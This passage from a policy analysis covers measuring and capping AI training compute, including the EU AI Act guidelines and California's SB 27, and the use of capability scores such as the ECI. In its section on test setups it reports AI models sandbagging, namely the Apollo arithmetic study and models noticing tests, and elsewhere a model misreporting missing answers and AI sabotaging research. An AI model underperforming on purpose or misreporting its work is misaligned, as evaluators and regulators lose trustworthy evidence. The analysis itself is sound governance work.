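That is 16% more than the estimate from the model. Most of the gap comes from idle time. Meta's utilisation figures cover only the time when the job was running. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, and the chips spent a little over 90% of the time on useful training. With 90% running time and 41% utilisation, Meta's figure for 16,384 chips, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The formula for the model also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with each other. Judging by the model's published dimensions, attention adds about 4%, which raises the estimate from the model to 3.95 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Tests and later training stages could account for the remaining difference of under 3%, but Meta did not break down its chip-hours.

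Utilisation is the easiest of these inputs to falsify. A developer that claimed 20% instead of 40% would halve its reported total, and an inspector who knew only the chip-hours could not detect this. An inspector who also knew the model's size and the amount of training data could estimate the total separately, then use that estimate and the chip-hours to work out the utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about 35% averaged over all the hours. A developer that claimed 15% for a similar job would need a good explanation for the difference.

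Both methods can be badly wrong for newer designs, many of which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct figure to use in the formula is 37 billion, because unused parameters take part in no arithmetic. This gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the European threshold, while using all 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

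DeepSeek also did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run on H800s, which have the same peak speeds as H100s. Combining the 8-bit peak with the 40% utilisation typical of 16-bit training would give 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, more than twice the total from the model. Utilisation was about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Any rule that uses the hardware method therefore has to specify which peak the utilisation refers to.

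### Decisions that change the total

These calculations cover one run of one model. A drafter must also decide which other work to count toward the model's total, and that decision can change the total far more than the choice of method.

Developers run many small experiments before a large training run, and sometimes abandon a large run halfway. Epoch AI has estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released, so a rule that counts only final runs would leave out most of the computation. Counting everything towards individual models requires dividing the experiments between them, which is difficult because an experiment on training methods may help with the next five models. A limit on a company's total computation avoids this problem because each experiment counts once, whichever models it helped.

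Synthetic data and distillation raise a similar question. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on that text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because it doesn't need the backward pass used in training.

| What the rule counts | Total for the small model (FLOP) |
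|---|---|
| Its own training | 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Also writing the text | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Also training the larger model | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The largest total is about 800 times the smallest. Counting the larger model's training seems excessive if a hundred small models learn from it, because the same 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be counted a hundred times. But leaving it out lets a developer pass much of a large model's ability to a small one while reporting a very small total.

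In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on some or all of them. The formula of six operations per parameter per token covers the training but omits the attempts, which take two operations per parameter for each token generated. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is eight operations per parameter per token. If it keeps a quarter of them, the model generates four tokens for each one used in training, and the total rises to 14. The hardware method tends to overcount. Chips usually work well below their peak while a model generates text, so applying the utilisation of an ordinary training run to these hours overstates the number of operations.

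Fine-tuning makes it unclear when a model is finished. A developer may keep training a model for months after release, and customers may train it further. Adding the calculations used for every later change to the original total would push some models over a limit long after anyone could have stopped the original run. Starting a new count for each change would let a developer stay under the limit by splitting one long run into several short ones.

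A plain count of FLOP also ignores precision. It counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 4-bit operation takes far less hardware. Some chips can run models on integers, and the EU's AI Act arguably leaves those operations out because it defines its unit in terms of floating-point numbers. Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53 both cover "integer or floating-point operations".

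Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. This can add up to a third to the operations that the chips perform. The formula leaves out these extra operations, but a meter inside the chip would count them. Two accurate measurements of the same run could therefore differ by up to a third, so the choice of measurement could determine whether a run near a cap exceeds it.

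### The European Commission's rules

The European Union has gone furthest in settling these questions. Under the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, a model's total includes the computation used for activities meant to improve its capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. On a plain reading, this includes the computation a larger model uses to write training text for a smaller one, but not the computation used to train the larger model.

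The European Commission added detail in guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025. A model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever its provider does to develop it afterwards belongs to the same model. The guidelines count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, whether it changes the parameters directly or produces training data. They exclude testing that serves only to diagnose the model, and the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Abandoned experiments appear to fall outside the count if nothing from them passes into the finished model. Inference for customers falls outside it too. (The Commission can revise guidelines more easily than the Act, so a drafter who wants to borrow these lists should copy them from the current version.)

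Providers may use either method, and should estimate the total before the large run begins. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%. Both estimates for Llama 3.1 405B easily meet that standard, and both put the model well above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the threshold, for a model that took 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An error of that size is acceptable for a reporting duty but would be too large for a cap with tradable permits.

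Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a company could fine-tune it with more computation than the systemic-risk threshold and still not count as the provider of a new model. If the company cannot find out the original total, it uses a third of the relevant threshold. This spares the thousands of small firms that adapt open models from counting as providers, but it leaves some very large modifications without a new provider.

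The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold may also change. Ansari notes that the Act allows for updates but contains no formula for them. He cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it periodically.

### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would instead cap the share of a company's computation that goes to frontier research and development. This would be an actual limit, unlike the reporting thresholds in SB 53. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the research share includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues are members of the AI Futures Project. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors.

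The cap would apply to a "very large frontier developer". Such a developer must have trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting both computation and staff pay. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

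| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The cap on the research share, and a waiting period before developers may use new models for their own AI research |
| July 2027 | The state's Office of Emergency Services may limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the developers' reports |

The bill does not yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the waiting period, so legislators would have to fill in both. The Office of Emergency Services would then review and adjust both limits every quarter, Focal News reports. Additional limits would require formal findings and a review of less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

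Developers would publish monthly reports showing how much of their computation goes to reducing risks, to research and development, and to serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The reports would also cover their models' capabilities and the results of staff surveys, including how much AI speeds up employees' work. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. Each violation could bring a civil fine of up to $1 million a day or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

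For the cap's first 18 months, no independent evaluator would have to verify the figures it relies on. Lifland and colleagues add that the regulator would have no power to audit during that time. This is a serious weakness because the bill's supporters expect the decisive period to come in 2027.

The definitions also leave gaps. The $1 billion test counts only research on models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company that spent $1.5 billion on research, $600 million of it on smaller models, would have $900 million that counted and would escape the cap. Models below the line are also exempt from the cap, so a covered developer could move some of its research to them. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is about a quarter the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and improved methods now get far more capability from that much computation than Meta did in 2024. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising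 the exemption. They also worry that start-ups could do research with a large developer's models without using up any of its allowance, and that the results would then reach the developer.

The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and April would be very early for a law of this kind to take effect. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced in Congress, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

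### Why supporters want to cap a share

The sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. They are mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks it could fully begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. Becker argues that the race between companies is overriding safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the press conference for the bill, thinks companies know of basic safety practices that would help but largely neglect them because none will risk falling behind (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A legal limit would apply to all the leading companies at once.

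These are reasons to slow research by some means. The argument for capping research's share of computation is that it takes effect immediately, because a developer has to move chips away from research on the day the cap begins. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) values the cap for this reason, but considers waiting periods for new models better suited to the long term and proposes combining the two. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in AI capabilities, by a year. Nobody can test this forecast in advance, and SB 27 may end up with a much looser percentage.

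A share cap also lets the company keep using its chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, an unrestricted developer puts 66% of its computation into making models more capable. A cap reduces this to 20%, while the part that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company sells more of its product during the slowdown, so the cap costs it less than switching the chips off would. Because the cap covers AI agents that do research, a developer can't avoid it by replacing training with inference inside its own laboratory, as it could avoid a limit on training.

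Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a limit on American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. Supporters of a limit use this argument to answer the worry that it would help China.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists two OpenAI employees and one Google DeepMind employee who support the bill. He endorses it too, but writes that he would not have done so a year ago, because he would have feared that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about "fractional compute caps".

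There is some evidence that share rules other than a cap on research can also be useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses an economic model in which safety research can get extra computation from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting point. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. This would favour the minimum safety share that SB 27 lets the Office of Emergency Services set. But the model assumes that the regulator tolerates only a limited delay to each new capability, whereas many of SB 27's supporters want the cap to cause a long delay.

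### Three ways to calculate a share

The share of a company's computation that goes to research has no unit, because the unit cancels when research is divided by the total. The size of the share still depends heavily on which unit is used whenever research uses chips differently from serving customers, as it usually does.

According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. They object that a developer can choose whichever measurement method and assignment of chips to jobs give the smallest research share.

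Suppose a company has 2,000 identical chips. It uses 1,000 for research with 16-bit numbers, and 1,000 to serve customers with 4-bit numbers, at which the chips run four times as fast. (Nvidia's B200 has this ratio between its peak speeds.) By chip-hours, research takes

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,000) = 50%.

By operations at peak speed, each customer chip counts four times as much as a research chip, so research takes

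1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4 × 1,000) = 20%.

Weighting each operation by its number of bits gives 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 for the research chips and 4 × 1,000 × 4 = 16,000 for the customer chips, so the research chips' share is again 50%.

The objection therefore holds. Under a 20% cap on research, the company would comply if the cap counted operations, but would have to move 600 of its 1,000 research chips to other work if it counted chip-hours. Counting operations would also let the company lower research's share without changing its research or the number of chips doing it. If it served customers at 8 bits, research would be 33% of its operations. Switching to 4 bits, which many companies would do anyway to save money, would cut that to 20%.

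"Operations" can mean either those the chips could have performed or those they did perform. Suppose the research chips reach 40% of their peak speed and the customer chips, which generate text, reach only 10%. Each research chip then performs as many operations as each customer chip, since 0.40 × 1 equals 0.10 × 4.

| Measure | Research share |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 50% |
| Operations at peak speed | 20% |
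| Operations at peak speed, weighted by bits | 50% |
| Operations performed | 50% |
| Operations performed, weighted by bits | 80% |

A company could truthfully report anything from 20% to 80% for the same building in the same month. If the law let developers choose the method of measurement, all five would presumably choose one that gives a figure near the low end, and a cap of 20% might change nothing.

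Chip-hours resist this kind of manipulation best, because an hour counts the same at any precision or utilisation. Their weakness is that they treat all chips alike. If a company has 50,000 B200s and 150,000 H100s and does all its research on the B200s, research takes 25% of the chip-hours but 43% of the capacity measured by total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying each chip's hours by its TPP, which a register would already contain, corrects for this. For a single type of chip, the weighted measure gives the same answer as plain chip-hours, and it does not change when the operator changes the precision of a job.

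Developers could still reduce their reported share by choosing which chips to use for which work. TPP ignores memory bandwidth, so a developer could generate the text for reinforcement learning on chips with fast memory and a low TPP score, and serve customers on chips with a high one. A company with only one type of chip could not do this. Lifland and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, because developers with a wider mix of hardware have more ways to reduce their reported share. Even so, a formula fixed in law would leave developers much less scope to manipulate the figure than letting them choose their own method.

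The total used to calculate the research share also needs a definition. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's computation is idle. If idle chips count towards the total, a developer can lower its research share by leaving more chips switched on but unused. Customer traffic can also count as research. The example's 66% research share includes two percentage points of customer traffic that the company later uses as training data.

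### Keeping and checking the logs

Chip-hours are also easier to record. A longer version of the same proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), would have each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would give the hours, chip type, kind of work, user, model and data. The company would weight the hours by chip type, sort the entries into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

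Dean and Larsen do not think such a log would be enough by itself to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. With further measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computation, a developer under their proposed 15% cap could be using 21% for research, two-fifths more than the law allows.

Limits that do not mention computation need the same records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a rule that delays the internal use of new models. A company could break this rule by running the model on chips that nobody monitors, so an auditor needs a complete register of the chips before trusting the company's logs for any of them.

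Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records as usable today. These records would give an auditor an independent total of the chip-hours used by a developer like OpenAI that rents its chips, but would help little with Google, which runs its models on its own chips. Software trained on readings such as power use and network traffic has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their jobs. SB 27 would require even finer distinctions, such as whether an agent writing code is working for a customer or for the developer's own researchers.

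Meters built into the chips could eventually replace estimates of operations with counts. In one design that Ansari describes, some 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would use up an allowance as the chip worked. The blocks would occupy less than 1% of an H100's area. In another, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that passes in and out of the chip and ensure that no operation was counted twice. Neither exists as a working product. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. Even on the shortest timeline, the chips would not be widespread until the middle of 2032, so the auditors who begin work under SB 27 in October 2028 would be reading logs that the developers wrote.

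## Using capability scores to set or adjust a limit

Even perfect logs would record only how much arithmetic a company's chips had performed. Developers get more capable models from the same amount of arithmetic every year, so a fixed limit on computation allows more capable models over time even if everyone obeys it. A regulator could correct for this by testing what models can do and using the results to set or adjust the limit.

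### How fast a limit on computation loosens

Better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, according to estimates cited by Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. The nine-month doubling time that Pistillo and colleagues cite is a factor of 2.5 a year. If the factor is *g*, a limit loosens tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years:

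| Yearly factor | Time to loosen tenfold | What 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP can do after three years, in FLOP at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

After three years, the fastest and slowest estimates differ by a factor of 27. A legislature could write automatic yearly cuts into a limit, but it would have to guess the rate. If it guessed too high, the law would soon ban models no more capable than those it once allowed.

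The two models whose training the previous section worked through show how large the savings can be. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and five months later DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which had taken less than a tenth as much. On its capability index, Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's model at 133 and Meta's at 129. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so DeepSeek's model may not really be better, but there is no sign that it is worse. (One pair of models says little about the average rate, since the two companies made very different design choices.)

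A fixed limit still slows progress. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Multiplying this by the gains from better methods gives total growth of 8 to 30 times a year. A fixed limit on each training run would cut that to between 2 and 6 times, leaving only the gains from better methods. A cap on a company's total computation would probably slow the search for better methods too, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

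Falling prices suggest that the loosening has continued. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so a regulator can't use them to measure training efficiency.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

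A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Examiners use the same kind of statistics to compare students who sat different exams.

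The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), starts from a simple assumption: a model's score on a test rises roughly in line with its capability, unless the test is far too easy or far too hard. The current index uses a smooth curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

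The program estimates how hard each test is from the results, by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the whole table. A model gets a place on the scale only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about the model's capability.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to these two. In data from 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that pace, the interval for Claude Fable 5 covers five and a half months of progress.

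A regulator would want to know who controls the index. Google DeepMind, whose own models are on the list, funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can at least rerun the calculation.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in hours. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fits a curve of the form

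chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and β is a slope. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1. It should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is therefore two hours. A law that mentioned a time horizon without the success rate would leave a fourfold gap for lawyers to argue over.

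Hours are easier to grasp than ECI points, but they depend on whom METR timed. On some tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors. For those tasks, an eight-hour ceiling based on the contractors' times would be about 48 minutes if based on the engineers' times. The estimates are also much less certain for the strongest models, because METR's task set has few tasks long enough that these models fail them.

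### Why companies could not trade capability scores

A permit needs an amount that its holder can divide, add to or sell, but Epoch AI itself says an ECI score is an abstract number on its own. Percentages of an ECI score are meaningless because they depend on where Epoch AI placed its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had placed them at 30 and 50, every ranking would be the same, but GPT-5 would look 67% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 15%.

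Differences between scores are safer for rough comparisons, but they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The formula assumes that, on any one test, a rise from 50% to 73% reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve could fit the results about as well but space the models differently.

A time horizon does have a true zero, so ratios make sense. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12, which is two and a half times as long. But a time horizon is not an amount of capability. The update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours, so if hours measured capability, a single version update in early 2026 would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same update was five points, or about four months of progress. Hours also can't be added across models, because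 two models that can each do one-hour tasks don't together make a model that can do two-hour tasks.

A capability score describes a model but doesn't measure how much of it a company is running. A model has the same score whether it runs on ten chips or a million. Scores also can't be added together or traded, so a company with two models that each score 150 can't count them as 300 or sell 20 points to a competitor. A score can still be used to place a model above or below a line, which requires only that the ranking is right.

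### Models that rank differently on different tests

The ranking is often unclear for the models that a regulator would care about most. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the output by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with their successors. Neither met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI.

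Most benchmarks would miss failures of this kind. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic when asked for one in the house style. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. That is sensible for research, but it means that 65% is an average over tasks that are still hard for models, so a legal limit of 65% would refer to a harder test every year.

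Another set of work tasks reverses the order. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in fields where it expects AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Both studies can be right because they sample different work.

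Where a regulator draws the line can therefore matter less than which score it uses. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate ECI scores by field:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

A ceiling of 165 on the overall score would ban GPT-6 Astra and allow Fable 5.1, while the same ceiling on the software score would do the opposite. If the fear is that AI will speed up AI research, the software score seems more relevant, but much of AI research consists of choosing experiments and judging results, which a software score doesn't measure well.

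Scores also change after a model's release. In a later October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166 instead of 164. Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, so a model can cross a limit without its developer changing it. Other indexes change more abruptly. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, reports that published comparisons gave Fable 5.1 a lead of 66 to 61 on an outdated version of a leading independent index, and that both models scored 53 on the current version. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes its own index, also had the two models tied in September. A ceiling of 60 on the index Le Recul describes would have banned both models under the old version and neither under the new one.

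### Test setups and the incentive to score badly

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which gives it the task and tools and keeps track of its work. In an extreme case reported by EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for the developer's system. On a test with a slope of 0.21, the ECI formula would turn that gap into 30 points of capability, or two years of progress at the recent pace. The full index would move far less because it averages over many tests, but a ceiling based on one or two tests would not benefit from that averaging.

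Scores also rise when a model uses more computation on each answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive a pattern that researchers had already observed, in which accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the computation used on an answer doubles. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 on the ECI, and the Pro version, which uses more computation on each answer, scores 161.7. A test for a ceiling should use the best tools and the largest budget that a user could plausibly afford, because if a model is legal only at low effort, users will soon run it at higher effort. Even then, testers cannot be sure they have found the best setup.

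Today developers want high scores, and some train their models for the tests, as Hong and colleagues note. Poor tests make this worse. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and judged one sound and three flawed; the other four came with too little information to judge. Keeping some questions secret helps, and Lifland and colleagues recommend private tests for any index a government relies on.

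Under a ceiling, developers would want low scores, and secret questions are less help against deliberate failure because a developer could train a model to fail at whole categories of work, then restore the skill later with a little fine-tuning. Even without such training, a model may do worse when a high score has consequences. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research gave several models a document saying that if they scored above 50% in arithmetic, their arithmetic skills would be removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, then got fewer problems right than it did without the warning. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, so testers cannot take a low score as proof of low ability. A high score is stronger evidence of ability, since a model can't easily pass a hard test by accident.

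### A ceiling on capability

TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the most far-reaching proposal for a ceiling, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the text calls the "corporate death penalty".

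The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Such a list makes sense because a ban that applied only once a system was superintelligent would come too late. A list also avoids squeezing every skill into one number. But someone must still choose a test and a pass mark for each trait, and most traits come in degrees. For example, it is unclear whether a ban on systems that can improve their own design would cover a model that writes most of the code for its successor while engineers choose the experiments. A low pass mark would ban products already on sale, and the magazine Reason argued in November that the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI. If the pass mark is high, the evidence may come too late to be useful.

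A numerical ceiling would be more precise, but not precise enough to justify prison sentences. Suppose the law set it at an ECI of 165. Claude Fable 5's central estimate, 162.5, is below that ceiling, but the top of its interval, 165.8, is above it. If the regulator required the whole interval to be below the ceiling, a developer would have to stop about three points short, which is nearly three months of progress. Using the central estimate instead would allow some models that are really above the ceiling. Courts would probably side with the accused in doubtful cases, so the effective ceiling would be higher than the stated one.

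A capability ceiling would also need a constant supply of harder tests. On ARC-AGI, with a difficulty of 145.4, the formula predicts 98.4% for a model at 165 and 99.4% for a model at 170. Telling those two models apart would take a very large number of questions and an answer key with no errors. The difficulty of the tests therefore has to be about level with the ceiling. If the ceiling is above today's best models, there is no model at that level to try the tests on beforehand.

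The other weakness is timing, because a developer learns a model's score only after at least some training, when the model may already exceed the limit. Testing at regular points during training would help, but it would not catch later improvements from better tools. It is also unclear who would be responsible if a customer's software pushed a permitted model above the limit.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually limit risk instead of capability. Under their preferred system, independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company's work creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A 1% chance each month amounts to about 11% over a year. Limiting risk would reward a company for choosing a safer method, which a capability ceiling does not. They concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the system more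 vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Assessors who disagreed about whether a risk was 1% could not settle the question by experiment.

### Scores as a signal for adjusting other limits

A government can also set the legal limit on something it can count and use capability scores only to decide when to change the limit. In a version proposed by Lifland and colleagues in August 2026, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%, so it would gain little by hiding capability research there, and auditors would not have to judge whether a project is really about safety. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the ECI, and raise or lower the minimum shares if progress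 was faster or slower than it wanted.

The weaknesses of capability scores matter less when the scores are used to set or adjust a limit. No company breaks the law by having a model that scores 166, and the regulator can correct an error from one review in the next. The regulator also needs only the general trend across many models. Companies would still have a reason to hide their best models, so the proposals would give outside evaluators access to models that a company uses only internally.

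The reviews should not be too frequent, because measurement error can hide small changes in the score. Suppose a government wanted to halve the recent pace from 14 ECI points a year to 7. After three months, the best model should have gained 1.75 points if the policy was working and 3.5 if it was having no effect. With an uncertainty of about three points either way on each score, the regulator could hardly tell these apart. After a year the gains would be 7 and 14, and the difference would be fairly clear. Similar models share some of the measurement error, so comparisons between them may be a little more precise than this suggests. Still, the quarterly reviews in California's SB 27 would mostly reflect noise if they relied on this kind of score.

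A regulator could also mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models, and tighten its limits in response. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year since. Around the same time, researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the things reasoning models do best, so part of the speed-up may come from the new tests. The regulator could guard against this by tracking a fixed set of tests alongside the updated index, and by looking at evidence other than test scores, such as how much faster companies complete their own research projects.

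### A waiting period instead of a score

The third of the August proposals starts as a cap on the capability of models that companies may use to automate their own AI research. To avoid having to measure capability, Lifland and colleagues suggest a waiting period instead. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. They expect this to slow recursive self-improvement. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

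If release dates stand in for the end of training, OpenAI's researchers could in mid-December 2026 use GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scores 158.6 on the ECI. They would have to wait until late January for GPT-5.5 Pro. Customers could meanwhile use GPT-6 Astra, at 166. (Training ends before release, so the real dates would be somewhat earlier.)

At the recent pace of progress, a nine-month wait would hold research models back by about 10 points on the capability score. If progress doubled in speed, the same wait would hold them back by about 21 points, so the rule would become stricter as the danger grew, without a new decision by the regulator. Unlike a fixed ceiling, a waiting period doesn't have to be renegotiated as models improve, and it never permanently bans a model.

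An inspector can check a date more easily than a capability. The company could give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished model, which is a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file does. Nine months later, a matching fingerprint would prove that the model was old enough, without the company having to hand it over. It is harder to establish which models the company's researchers are really using, and that still takes a chip register and logs.

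Companies improve models after the main training run, and any change to the parameters would change the fingerprint. If every change restarted the nine-month wait, a developer could not fix a security flaw in a research model without losing use of the model for that time. But if small changes were exempt, developers would make as many of their improvements as possible that way, and the regulator would again have to meter fine-tuning. A sensible compromise might allow corrections that use a tiny fraction of the original training computation, with a limit on their total.

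Better tools and more computation per answer would also make an old model stronger without changing its weights, so a nine-month-old model might be only a few months behind in practice. The rule also doesn't limit how many copies of the model a company may run, so a developer with enough chips could put a million of them to work on research.

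## Whether AI agents can be counted

A government could try to stop a developer from putting a million copies of a permitted model to work by limiting the number of copies. It would first have to define what counts as one copy. An AI agent has no casing or serial number, and people use the word "agent" for several different things.

### One task, one agent or fifty

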